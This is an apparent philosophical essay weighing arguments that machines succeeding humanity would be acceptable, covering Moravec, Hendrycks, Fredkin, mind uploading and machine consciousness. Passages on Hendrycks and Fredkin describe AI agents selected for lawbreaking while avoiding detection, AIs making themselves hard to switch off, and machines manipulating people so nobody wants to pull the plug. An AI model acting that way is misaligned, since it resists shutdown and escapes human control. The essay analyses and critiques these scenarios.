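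Since Moravec was mainly interested in culture, a cultural parasite may be the better test. Hendrycks uses the example of Nazism, which spread rapidly from mind to mind and got millions of people killed, including millions of the Germans it claimed to serve. The premise looks worse if a defender replies that Nazism lost the war and so was not very fit, because that reply implies that Nazism would have been good if it had won.

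In any case, Moravec can't have believed that evolution's results were good because evolution had produced them, since he complained about several of them. He told Platt that the human body was badly designed for a scientist, that people live just long enough to start figuring things out, and that we have Stone Age brains in cities of millions. In *Mind Children* he objected that genes survive death in new combinations while much of what a mind has learned is lost.

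Intelligence is good or bad depending on what its owner does with it, so more of it is not always better. A fluke clever enough to design drugs that controlled the behaviour of people as well as ants would be far more intelligent than any existing fluke, and we would have every reason to prefer the existing ones. The idea that more intelligence is better clearly appealed to Moravec, whose 1978 essay ends with a single great mind spreading out from the solar system and turning lifeless matter into thought. Farmer and Belin suggest that great intelligence might bring a kind of enlightened behaviour that we cannot imagine. If true, that would support the idea, but it is a factual claim, and they offer it only as a possibility.

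Another candidate is that the survival of culture matters rather than the survival of bodies. Moravec points out that everyone dies anyway, and that whatever immortality we can hope for lies in our children and our culture. He also called the machines our children, but that is a claim about who they would be and does not depend on evolution. If conquerors killed an entire people and then lovingly preserved its books, performed its music and extended its mathematics, the culture would survive, and might even flourish as never before. But hardly anyone would say that the victims had lost nothing important, because most of us value a culture largely for the people who live in it.

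Moravec's real premise seems to have been that wider possibilities are better. When Platt pressed him on why he wanted such radical change, he asked whether we really want "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He said that people had already played out most of the interesting scenarios in human relationships, that the machines would have far more interesting stories, and "what is life but a set of stories?" He said he wanted to push things in the direction of "expanded possibilities". The last pages of *Mind Children* fit this premise. In them he says he has argued for the goal of "further improved vision", which may reveal new worlds, and he presents this as a goal that people can choose.

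Moravec's premise that more possibilities are better is appealing, and it explains his cheerfulness better than anything about DNA does, but it counts bad possibilities as well as good ones. New diseases and new ways of causing pain would also give the world more possibilities. Moravec would presumably say that he meant interesting possibilities, but war is interesting too, at least to people who read about it afterwards. His soap opera remark treats human life as something to watch. A spectator who has seen billions of love affairs may well tire of them, but that doesn't make them dull for the people involved, who have usually had only a few.

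If wider possibilities are what make the future good, then whether a takeover by machines would be good depends on whether it widens them, not on whether it continues evolution. Platt wondered whether Moravec had wished to be more than human before he had a proof that this was a good idea. That would not make the proof wrong, but it could explain why Moravec saw so little difference between predicting a takeover and approving of it.

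### Penrose, Farmer and Belin

Even someone who shares Moravec's values has to ask whether competition between machines would serve them. He told Platt that machines in space would compete to make their ways of thinking more pervasive, in a world where "almost everything that happens is meaningful". He did not explain why whatever won that competition should be meaningful.

Roger Penrose raised a doubt of this kind when he reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. Moravec had discussed the possibility that computer viruses might mutate, so that natural selection would begin to operate among programs, and thought that "the fun has just begun". Penrose found Moravec's calm alarming. He wrote that natural selection among living things was stable and effective, if ruthless, but that it had had "thousands of millions of years of practice". He could hardly imagine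 anyone ever trusting a similar process among information systems.

Penrose's conclusion seems better than his reason for it. Natural selection does not become less harsh over time. After billions of years it still produces liver flukes, and it has driven most species that ever lived to extinction. But over that time many predators, parasites and diseases have reached a rough balance with the creatures they live on. A new kind of selection would start without those balances and would probably run much faster. That is a good reason to be wary of it, but also a reason not to put much trust in natural selection.

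Farmer and Belin took selection among machines just as seriously in a paper written for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms that were alive under any reasonable definition. To show that this was plausible, they listed eight properties of living things, such as reproducing, storing a description of oneself and using energy from the surroundings, and checked computer viruses against the list. The viruses of the day had most of these properties. They fell short mainly in robustness and the ability to evolve, because a random change to a virus's program nearly always destroyed it. Even so, one of them had halted computing at many American universities and national laboratories in the autumn of 1988.

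Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve very fast because their evolution would be partly Lamarckian. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals pass on what they acquire in life, so that a giraffe that stretches its neck has offspring with longer necks. Giraffes don't evolve this way, but culture does, since people can teach what they have learned. Farmer and Belin argued that bodies would too once organisms could read and rewrite their own designs. In their example, a giraffe that realised longer necks would be useful could engineer its offspring to have them. At first people would do the redesigning, as they do with cars, and later the machines might do it themselves.

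Farmer and Belin's argument is close to Moravec's so far, but their verdict is different. They say that artificial organisms could be either "the ugliest terrestrial disaster" or "the most beautiful creation of humanity", depending on what people make. Our successors may be cold and malevolent if we fail as creators, or wiser than we are if we succeed. Farmer and Belin worry most about military use, because people who built self-reproducing weapons and later changed their minds might be unable to dismantle them. Even the good outcome would be bittersweet. They compare it to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which parents watch their children become something magnificent and cannot follow them.

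This improves on Moravec because it rightly places the value in the machines' character rather than in the fact that they come next. Farmer and Belin are less careful when they urge readers not to reject artificial life out of fear, on the grounds that no species has lasted forever and that change is the natural order of evolution. The fact that every person dies does not excuse murder. They also say that shunning artificial life "without deeper consideration" would show a "shallow anthropocentrism". That may be fair, but a person could consider the matter deeply and still decide against it.

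There is also some tension in Farmer and Belin's hopes. They call artificial life inevitable because economic and political pressures will drive it, and they ask people to steer it in a good direction. But the same pressures would influence how people steer it. Armies want weapons for much the same competitive reasons that companies want better machines. Farmer and Belin can only hope that people will be wise enough to make treaties in time.

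### Hendrycks reaches the opposite verdict

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, developed this worry into a full argument in 2023. He agrees with Moravec that evolution will apply to machines and that they will be fitter than people, and concludes this is a reason for alarm.

Natural selection, on his account, does not depend on DNA. It needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since they differ in design and goals, developers base new versions on old ones, and successful systems attract more copies and imitators. Hendrycks supports this with the Price equation, which in its usual form is

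change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of some trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures the tendency of individuals with more of the trait to leave more copies. The second measures changes in the trait during copying (Δz) and is zero if the copies are exact.

Suppose that half of all AI agents will break the law when they can get away with it, and the other half never will. Companies make three exact copies of each lawbreaker and one of each law-abiding agent. The average number of copies, w̄, is then 2, and the covariance between lawbreaking and number of copies is 0.5, so the share of lawbreakers rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 50% to 75%. After another round it is 90%. The arithmetic would be the same if the trait were honesty and the honest agents left three copies each. The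 equation can't predict which traits will spread until someone supplies the numbers, and it can't show which traits are good.

Hendrycks therefore has to show that selection would favor the harmful traits. He imagines a company that tells its AI agent to pursue a goal without breaking the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent has more options, so on the whole it does better, and others copy it. Similarly, an AI is more likely to survive if it has become so entangled in a firm's daily business that switching it off would be a nuisance. Such traits can accumulate without anyone wanting them, and quickly, because many generations of AI might pass in the time that humans take to produce one.

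He accuses those who welcome a takeover, including, in his view, the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, of "conflating evolution with progress and goodness". He adds that evolution would be bad for the machines themselves. Living things have put enormous effort into claws, shells and toxins just to keep up with one another, and where most individuals are generous, a few cheats can usually prosper by exploiting them. Moravec had told Platt that robots in space would seldom go to war, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". He may be right about open war, but organisms can also exploit each other without fighting, as cuckoos do when other birds raise their chicks and flukes do when they live inside cows. Machines could likewise avoid war and still spend their existence deceiving and exploiting each other, which isn't the future Moravec was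 looking forward to.

After Hendrycks's paper first came out, Geoffrey Hinton said it was quite conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Moravec had expressed a similar view in 1978, but Hendrycks added Hinton's remark to a later version of the paper as a warning.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument with more examples of selfish AI, which show that its broad definition of selfishness weakens it. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. The *Overview* therefore includes AI managers that lay off thousands of workers, and AIs that help people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. A steam drill that replaced railroad workers would also count. Because any machine that does a job more cheaply is selfish by this definition,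 Hendrycks can easily show that selfish AIs will spread. Showing that they will lie or seize power is much harder, and for that he relies on his stories about competition.

An older objection is that people choose which machines to copy. Farmer and Belin expected designers to rework the machines for the benefit of both sides, which sounds more like breeding than natural selection. People bred dogs from wolves, and dogs that bit their owners were less likely to have puppies. If customers avoid AIs that harm them, good behaviour similarly makes an AI more likely to be copied.

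Hendrycks grants that there are commercial reasons to make AI safe, but he thinks the demand for performance has outweighed them. He points to the move from Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, to systems such as AlphaZero and ChatGPT, which learn for themselves in ways nobody fully understands. This history shows that competition can leave people with less insight into how machines work, but not that the machines have become more selfish, since AlphaZero was no more hostile to people than Deep Blue was. The loss of insight still matters to the comparison with breeding, because a breeder can select only for what he can see. An AI that merely appears useful may be copied as often as one that is useful, and the breeder's control weakens further if AIs begin to design their own successors. Even then, Hendrycks does not think the outcome is fixed. Selection needs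 competition, and he allows that countries and companies could prevent it if they coordinated on an unprecedented scale.

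## Would people live on in the machines that replaced them?

Moravec denied that a takeover by machines would be the end of humanity, even if no biological humans remained. When Platt suggested that the machines would eventually bring about our demise, he replied, "I don't consider it a demise." He argued that people could move their minds into machines, a process now called mind uploading. He also argued that the machines would be our children, so their takeover would no more be an extinction than the arrival of a new generation is. Only uploading, if it works, would keep particular people alive, but descent might still mean that humanity had continued in another form.

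### The robot surgeon

Moravec hated the thought of being left out. He wrote in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, that a long life would lose much of its point if we spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". Genetic engineering would not help enough, because neurons switch less than a thousand times a second. A human brain in a robot body would be just as slow. The mind itself had to get out of the brain, and he described an operation for the purpose:

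1. The patient lies awake, with only her skull anaesthetised. A robot surgeon opens it and places on the brain a hand that bristles with microscopic instruments.
2. The hand scans the top few millimetres and picks up the pulses passing among the neurons. From these the surgeon writes a program that models how the layer behaves.
3. The program runs on a computer beside the table and receives the same inputs as the tissue. Patient and surgeon compare its signals with the real ones on a screen, and the surgeon adjusts it until they match almost perfectly.
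4. The patient gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes override the layer's own signals and send out the program's signals instead. She presses and releases it, and should notice no difference.
5. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts the useless tissue away and sucks it out.
6. The hand sinks slightly deeper and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts its hand out, and the old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient opens her eyes in a new body of whatever style and colour she chose.

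In an earlier version, *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), the surgeon replaces clumps of about a hundred neurons. Moravec's 1978 estimate of 40 billion neurons would mean 400 million clumps. At one clump a second, the operation would last more than twelve years, so the later switch to layers was a sensible improvement.

The button lets the patient try each step before it becomes irreversible, which makes the operation seem safe, but it tests much less than it appears to. The screen has already shown that the program sends the rest of the brain nearly the same signals as the tissue did, so the rest of the brain will react in nearly the same way, and the patient will say that she feels no difference. If the layer had contributed anything to her experience besides those signals, she would have no way of reporting the loss.

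Penrose, who called the passage horrific, raised a similar worry in The New York Review of Books. A volunteer might well not notice when a small part of his brain stopped working. As the surgeon removed more, less of him would remain to notice anything, and his awareness would disappear whatever the computer went on to do. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks this is unlikely. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he argues that a patient whose consciousness faded while she behaved exactly as before would have to be badly wrong about her own experience, even though she reasoned as well as ever. That would be very strange, but its strangeness is only weak evidence that it wouldn't happen, because nobody has performed the operation.

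### A person as a pattern

Even if the computer is conscious, it could still be somebody else who merely remembers having been the patient. To rule this out, Moravec needs a view he called pattern identity, which holds that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", and "the rest is mere jelly". He contrasted it with body identity, the view that a person is the particular material of a particular body. Pattern identity has some support, since our bodies replace much of their material over the years and nobody thinks this kills us.

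Moravec tested his view on a machine from science fiction that scans a traveller, takes him apart atom by atom, and sends the description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate. If two receivers pick up the signal, two people walk out, and Moravec held that both are the traveller. He compared a person to a message such as "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books print it. But because people change, he also held that the loss from killing one duplicate grows as the two become more different. Killing one at the instant of arrival loses nothing, because everything that person might have done is still possible, but after a year of separate lives, killing either one is murder.

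John McCarthy, in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, suggested that Moravec elaborate the chapter on these questions. It was good advice, because the philosopher Derek Parfit had already described a case that challenges the rule, which he calls the Branch-Line Case. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines that he often travels to Mars by such a machine. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that the new scanner does not destroy the traveller. Soon afterwards Parfit speaks over a screen to his replica on Mars, and learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book, which Parfit finds only a little consoling.

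By Moravec's rule, the man on Earth loses very little by dying, since almost everything in his head is safe on Mars. But the man on Mars feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself, and only the man on Earth will feel the heart attack. The comparison with a message fails here because a novel survives when someone burns one copy, but the copy, unlike the man, can't fear its own destruction. Moravec's rule measures how much information the world would lose if the man died, but not what he himself would lose.

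Parfit himself accepts that the replica is somebody else, but denies that this matters much. He argues that we have reason to care instead about whether someone in the future has our memories, character and intentions, and the replica has them all. Uploading would then be about as good as ordinary survival, even if the upload were not strictly the same person. Parfit therefore does not have to say that two people who cannot feel each other's pains are one person. But Parfit (1987) points out in *A Response* that the claim also implies that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and copied, because nothing deeper connects him to himself tomorrow than connects him to a replica. He admitted that he found this hard to believe. The arguments stunned his concern for his own future for a while, and then his old belief came back.

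So Parfit's view gives Moravec's patient a good reason to agree to the operation and a good reason to care less about its result.

### Does it help to go slowly?

Many people who would refuse the scanner think they might survive the surgeon, who replaces the brain gradually and never leaves two complete people in the room. Chalmers gives an argument for each half of this reaction. His pessimistic argument is that if a scan leaves the original person alive, the upload is plainly someone else. Destroying the original during the scan does nothing to the upload, so the upload seems to be someone else in that case too. In his optimistic argument, surgeons replace one per cent of a brain every month. Nobody dies from losing one per cent and getting a working substitute, so the same person should still be there after a hundred months, when none of the original brain is left.

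The optimistic argument is risky because it moves from many harmless steps to a harmless total. Parfit's Physical Spectrum, a range of cases in which a machine replaces some proportion of a person's cells with exact duplicates, all at once, shows why. At one per cent, the result is clearly the same person, but at a hundred per cent, as in the scanner case, most people think the result is a copy. Few people would name a percentage at which the person dies. Parfit thinks there is no hidden answer, just as there is none when a club stops meeting and some of its members later start another with the same name and rules.

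Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the slow method by appealing to immanent causation, which roughly means that a thing's earlier states bring about its later ones from within. In gradual replacement, each stage of the mind grows out of the one before, whereas a scanned mind has to be recorded and then rebuilt. This difference is real, but it is less clear that it decides who survives. If the surgeon kept the removed tissue alive and later reassembled it in another skull, there would be a woman with the brain the patient was born with, and a machine that had come about exactly as Moravec describes. Many of us would say that the woman was the patient. A defender of the slow method can answer that she is the copy, because her brain stopped working as a whole and the machine never did. That answer is consistent, but I doubt that her family would accept it. It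 is also uncomfortable for the question of who survives to depend on what the surgeon does with the removed tissue.

### After the operation

Even if the patient wakes up in the machine, Moravec did not expect her to stay the same person for long. Her new computer has a speed control, which she turns up a thousandfold. She now has hours to think about how to catch a falling cup. To avoid going mad with boredom, she edits her program so that boredom sets in later. A month of events now feels like most of a century, so she also needs more memory. She can copy herself and merge the copies' memories, and she can merge memories with other people. Others will often have better skills than hers, and the incentive to swap hers for theirs will be "overwhelming". In the long run, Moravec wrote, she will remember mostly other people's experiences.

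If a person is a pattern, then by Moravec's own standard a person whose pattern dissolves into a shared pool no longer exists. He came close to saying so in 1993, when he described a mind that "could in no sense be considered any longer human" (quoted in Filiss, *Uploading*). Leithauser had made a similar point about death in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his 1989 review of *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*, suggesting that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that man may make himself extinct on the day he makes himself immortal. That seems too strong if it means that nobody should want to live longer. We also don't mourn children as dead when they grow into adults who remember little of their childhood. But children grow up under the care of people who want it to go well for them, while Moravec's uploads change because they must keep up with competitors.

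In 1986 he drew the conclusion himself. He argued that an immortal cannot survive unchanged, and that over a very long time the universe shapes whatever lives in it, so it "makes no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on our heritage alone or together with copies of us. The claim is startling in an essay that offers uploading as a way to avoid being left behind. It is also poorly argued, since everyone alive now will be dead in two hundred years, but whether they die today still matters a great deal to them.

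Uploading would also save only those who could get it. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he has signed up with a company called Nectome to do it. The article asks who would own the computers that ran uploaded minds, and predicts that the rich would keep everyone else out. That is a guess, and computing has long been getting cheaper. But ownership would matter even if computing were free, because whoever controlled the computers could switch off the people on them.

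### Children of our minds

*Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) relays a guest's account of a recent Silicon Valley dinner. The host told guests who worked in AI that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload themselves instead. The remark conflates Moravec's ideas of surviving by uploading and having machines as descendants, because uploading would let the guests live on but would not give them children.

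Moravec's mind children are new minds. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that intelligent machines would grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values", so we could see them as children of our minds. He told Platt that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it.

Comparing robots to children assumes that robots can count as members of humanity. All the adults of 1850 are dead, and humanity is not extinct, because the people who came after them were human. If the last generation of people left only robots behind, humanity would have continued only if robots could count as members of it, and calling them children doesn't show that they can. The comparison also makes the succession sound gentler than Moravec's account of it. Children usually inherit the house after their parents die, but in the future Moravec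 described to Platt, the machines turn to the Earth while people are still living on it. In *Mind Children* he wrote of the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", in a passage reproduced by organism.earth. If a generation of human children killed their parents, the species would survive, but that would not be an ordinary change of generations.

We see children as continuing their parents even when they are adopted or stepchildren, so genes are not essential. Upbringing seems to matter more, and by that standard machines could fairly count as continuing us too. Moravec described the robots of the 1980s as newborns that needed parental care. The language models of 2026 learn from an enormous body of human writing, so they take more from us than any robot he could have programmed by hand.

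But nobody has to teach an adopted child to feel hunger or fear, to want company, or to love people back. Parents teach her songs partly so that she will enjoy them. A machine that knew every song and enjoyed none of them would continue its makers only in the way a library does, which is worth leaving behind but which no parent would accept in place of a daughter.

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI from 1984 to 1993, takes the idea of descent more literally. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of the person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. He says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music and law. The AIs will pass these on when they build better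 AIs, so he argues that they are "literally our descendants" and that fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake. He compares them to people who move into space, and says it would be silly to ban emigration now to protect the people of Earth from space people who do not yet exist.

Hanson's definition of descendants includes AIs, but it also includes a great many others. A girl in Seoul who learns the violin from recordings of Bach would be a descendant of Bach. People who are sad to have no descendants are not usually consoled by the thought of their pupils' pupils. And emigrants to space would be people, whereas it is disputed whether AIs would be.

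Hanson also grants that some hostility to space might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to it than other people's. In the case of AI, every parent of a biological child is in that position. Hanson could reply that the AIs are the parent's descendants as well, but his argument would then depend entirely on how he defines "descendant".

### Bringing back the dead

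Moravec also told Platt that the robots would be much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are. He said they would be interested in us as their past, and with enough computing power they could trace the movements of atoms backwards and rebuild our whole civilisation as a simulation. He thought this would require very little of them. Leithauser quotes the fuller account in *Mind Children*, in which a simulator made from the matter of a neutron star models the whole surface of the Earth. According to pattern identity, the people in it would be as real as we are, and later minds could bring them out and give them robot bodies.

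Penrose called the idea of working out the past in this way "a total misconception". He wrote that no increase in computing power would make it possible and that nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough to start. Moravec partly concedes this when he describes the simulator making random choices at key points and producing "different plausible outcomes". That defeats his proposal on its own terms, because pattern identity says that a person survives if the pattern does. A plausible pattern filled in by guesswork belongs to somebody who might have lived, so simulating it would not bring back your great-grandmother.

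The robots would also have to want to bring people back. Chalmers doubts that our successors would care to reconstruct everyone who ever lived. He considers leaving money in a bank to pay them, but wonders whether the financial system would last. Moravec joked to Platt that the robots could use data compression to remove "the redundant stuff that isn't important". In 1986 he had written that a superintelligent being who imagined a person in detail might "skip the boring parts". Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes a passage from Moravec's unfinished next book in which people swallowed by the expanding machines live on as simulations without noticing the change. They are secure because powerful minds value them, so their safety depends on those minds staying interested.

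### Penrose's three positions

Whether through uploading or descent, the machines carry on very little of what we care about if they have no experiences. Penrose complained that Moravec never told his readers how controversial his assumption about this was. He set out three positions that a reasonable person might hold:

- *Strong AI.* The right computation is enough for consciousness, even if a set of cogs and wheels carries it out.
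- *Searle's view*, after the philosopher John Searle. A computer could in principle simulate the brain and control a robot exactly as a person would. But computation alone does not produce awareness, pain, hope or understanding.
- *Penrose's own view.* Computation does not produce consciousness, and conscious thinking also involves physical processes that no computer can simulate. A computer therefore can't even reproduce what people do.

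If strong AI is true, the machines could have lives that go well or badly for them. Moravec's hopes would then be possible but not necessarily likely, since a takeover might be wonderful or might fill the solar system with misery.

If Searle is right, the surgeon kills every patient and leaves behind a machine that acts as if the patient had survived. Moravec's "mind children" would not be conscious either. He told Platt that the machines would have far more interesting stories than ours, but on Searle's view there would be no one to find them interesting. Penrose thought that the future of consciousness would then be "a dismal one", with conscious beings ruled by "insentient robots". Even that would be better than replacement, since people would still exist.

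Penrose's own view is the most reassuring, since he thought computers would remain tools and people would go on supplying the guidance and motivation. He allowed that an adequate simulation might be possible if it used the same physical action that underlies consciousness. But such a machine would presumably be conscious, so on this view unconscious machines could never fully take our place.

Searle thought a machine made of materials other than neurons might be conscious, though readers can easily mistake his view for a prejudice in favour of neurons. He corrected a reviewer on this point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that brains cause consciousness and that anything else that causes it must have the relevant causal powers too. Running the right program would not be enough to provide those powers.

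Moravec replied to Searle in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999). Searle's best-known argument imagines a man who follows written rules to hold a conversation in a language he does not understand. Moravec estimated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of work to produce each second of conversation, and said that the understanding lay in the changing patterns on the man's mountain of notes. He suggested that experience comes from self-attribution. On this view, a machine that can attribute feelings to others, as people do, can also attribute them to itself, and it then has an inner life from its own point of view.

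This is a good explanation of why a machine might believe it was conscious. But Searle disputes that believing this is the same as feeling something, so the reply will persuade mainly those who already agree with it. Moravec also thought that consciousness depends on how one interprets a pattern, and he accepted the strange consequence that, under some very complicated interpretation, there are conscious beings in the jiggling particles of a rock. This didn't trouble him, because we could never manage the interpretation and so could never meet them. Yet he also looked forward to machines that would turn lifeless matter into mind, and it is unclear what those machines would add if rocks are already full of minds.

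### What can mathematics show?

Penrose based his argument on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. He argued that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their thinking cannot consist of following such rules. Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, answered with an imaginary conversation in which a robot offers Penrose the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." If he believes it, he has made a mistake. Everyone else can see that it is true, but this hardly shows that they have a mental power he lacks. Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent rules, and mathematicians have no proof that their own thinking is consistent.

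Machines have since become good at mathematics. In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and by 2026 AI was solving problems that mathematicians had left open. These results are strong evidence against Penrose's claim that computers would never achieve insight or intelligence "no matter how rapidly and powerfully they may be able to perform". They do not refute the argument from Gödel, which concerns what a fixed set of rules could ever prove, because no list of theorems can settle that. But Penrose also drew the practical conclusion that people would always supply the guidance, and a limit that has not stopped machines from doing original mathematics gives that conclusion little support.

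Penrose could say that the machines get the right answers without understanding them, but he would then be moving to Searle's view that a computer can do what we do without having a mind.

Searle's view and strong AI are both compatible with computers proving new theorems, so the machines' results can't favour one over the other. But the results make both more likely, and Penrose's view less likely. Someone who gave each of the three positions a probability of one third, and then abandoned Penrose's, would give Searle's one half. So as the machines improve, we have to take the outcome that Penrose called dismal more seriously.

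### A civilisation with nobody in it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a similar outcome without relying on Searle. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a society of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Human minds combine many abilities in one conscious whole, but he suggested that this may not be the most efficient arrangement for a digital mind. If specialised modules that traded services with each other did better, they might outcompete minds like ours, and none of the modules would need to be conscious.

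Moravec imagined uploads swapping skills and memories until nobody could say where one person ended and another began. He assumed that experience would survive these exchanges. But even if strong AI is true, only some computations are conscious. Moravec thought that the sensory and motor parts of the brain, which work largely unconsciously, might have a million times the computing power of the conscious part. Penrose asked how he would explain why that small part is conscious when the rest is not. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether a more efficient mind would still be conscious.

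Moravec avoided the problem by asking Platt how anyone could prove that a robot was not conscious if it said that it was and seemed to be. That was a fair challenge in 1995, but it is much weaker now. Language models learn from writing in which people constantly describe their feelings, so a model would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it had feelings. In *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues therefore look inside the systems for features that a conscious system should have according to scientific theories of consciousness. Some theories, for example, hold that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Researchers can check whether an AI system is built in a similar way, and become more or less confident that it is conscious.

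Checking for these indicators is much better than asking the machine, but it tells us most if one of the theories that explain consciousness by how a system processes information is correct. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If he or Searle is right, engineers could build successors that had every indicator on the list and still felt nothing.

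## Do practical reasons make replacement acceptable?

Someone who doubts that people would live on in the machines may still accept their takeover for practical reasons. Fredkin and Moravec both argued that nobody could prevent it. Moravec added that people would choose it, that machines could live in space and outlast disasters on Earth, and that they would make everyone rich in the meantime.

### Fredkin's interview

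Fredkin explained his reasons to McCorduck for *Machines Who Think*. He said AIs with independent goals would eventually exist "no matter what we do". He did not know whether there was a way to postpone or even avoid this, and he thought it would be very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than you as a slave. Even talking to one would be hard, he said, and he imagined two such machines, Sam and George, talking to each other. In the time it took a visitor to ask Sam what they were talking about, Sam would have said more to George than all the people who ever lived had said, so Sam could only answer, "Things in general."

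He also expected hardware to become so cheap that nobody could control who had it. For five dollars he could already buy a better machine than one that had cost five million twenty years earlier, and he expected that a paper boy would one day be able to buy enough computing power for AI with a month's earnings. At Moravec's rate of tenfold every five years, that millionfold fall in price would take thirty years instead of twenty, so the paper boy would have to wait longer. A lone genius, perhaps a kid, might then develop AI in private using other people's research. He thought that governments could not license computers, and that nothing short of making the use of electricity a capital offence, everywhere and at once, might prevent this. To him, the restraint that Weizenbaum wanted therefore amounted to "bringing time to a halt".

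Fredkin argued that rivals would not wait either, and said that the Russians were "working on it like crazy". He didn't think they were evil. He thought they knew that the first to build such a machine could influence the whole world. AIs might make tens of thousands of years of human social progress in a few hours, so the winner might not even be a country. If it happened at Stanford, the Stanford AI laboratory might suddenly have immense power. McCarthy had suggested asking an AI what to do, but Fredkin replied that this assumed the good guys would have one first. He also thought that pulling the plug would not work, because a machine that smart could make sure nobody wanted to, for instance by handing out cures for diseases. His colleagues got annoyed when he raised these worries and advised him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming, but he thought that would be too late.

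Fredkin concluded that researchers should do the work carefully and for the benefit of all society, because someone would do it anyway. He did not conclude that the result would be good. In a 1982 recording, Getty Images' *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982*, he ranks the appearance of AI with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life, but an event can be that important without being welcome.

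Some of his reasons have held up better than others. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without building anything of the kind. Hardware did become cheap, as promised, and a phone now has more computing power than any machine of 1979. But the most capable AI of 2026 comes from a few companies with enormous data centres, so for now a government that wanted to stop the work would know which companies to approach. Fredkin told McCorduck that big laboratories were only a temporary phase, and he may yet be right if costs keep falling.

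Fredkin's remedy has a more serious problem. He thought the only way to find a mad scientist building AI in the mountains of Ecuador was to have another AI look for him, and he admitted that the means of protection were "the very same things we're protecting ourselves against". Careful researchers would therefore protect everyone only if they finished first and their machine did what they wanted, but he had just said that it was very hard to make such a machine do what anyone wanted.

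### From "unstoppable" to "acceptable"

Moravec drew a more cheerful lesson from the same belief. He told Platt that people like himself might have a little influence, but "we're like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He said that progress is inflicted on people just as natural evolution is. Hugo de Garis reached a similar conclusion from military rivalry, and Richard Sutton still calls the succession inevitable.

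Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that we should approve of the outcome. Death is inevitable, but doctors still postpone it and make it less painful. If supersession is inevitable, its date and manner may not be, which is why Fredkin's advice to take care makes sense. The boulder image also fits badly with Moravec's own life. A mosquito can hardly be blamed for where a boulder goes, but it also has no reason to push, whereas Moravec told Platt that pushing was "by far the most productive use of my time".

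Believing that nobody can stop the machines may also help make it true. Suppose ten laboratories could each build a dangerous machine. Each laboratory values the outcome where all ten stop at 10, racing at 4 whatever the others do, and stopping while any other continues at 0. It does better by stopping only if the chance that all nine others stop is above 40%. If it thinks each of them is 90% likely to stop, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so it races. If it thinks each is 95% likely to stop, the chance rises to about 63%, so it stops. A small loss of confidence can therefore lead all ten to race even though each would prefer that they all stopped, and a respected scientist who tells them that stopping is hopeless may cause that loss.

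This works only if the laboratories would prefer that everyone stop. If each would most like to race while the others hold back, confidence that the others will do so makes racing more tempting, and only inspections and penalties can help. Fredkin's picture of a first laboratory with immense power is closer to this second case. Restraint would then be harder to arrange but not impossible, since governments exist partly to deal with people who each want an exemption from rules that bind everyone else.

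### One robot at a time

When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not love the boulder, Moravec said "they'll get used to it". He also denied that anyone would impose the change on them, since people would choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot. He thought they would want one, then one that learned, and then a really nice one that claimed to be conscious and had their best interests at heart. The fourth generation would add intelligence and, "because it loves you", would explain why something you want to do is not what you should do.

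Moravec's claims that progress is inflicted on people and that people choose it are hard to reconcile. But the claim about choice deserves its own answer, since most of us think adults should be free to buy a robot that cleans the bathroom.

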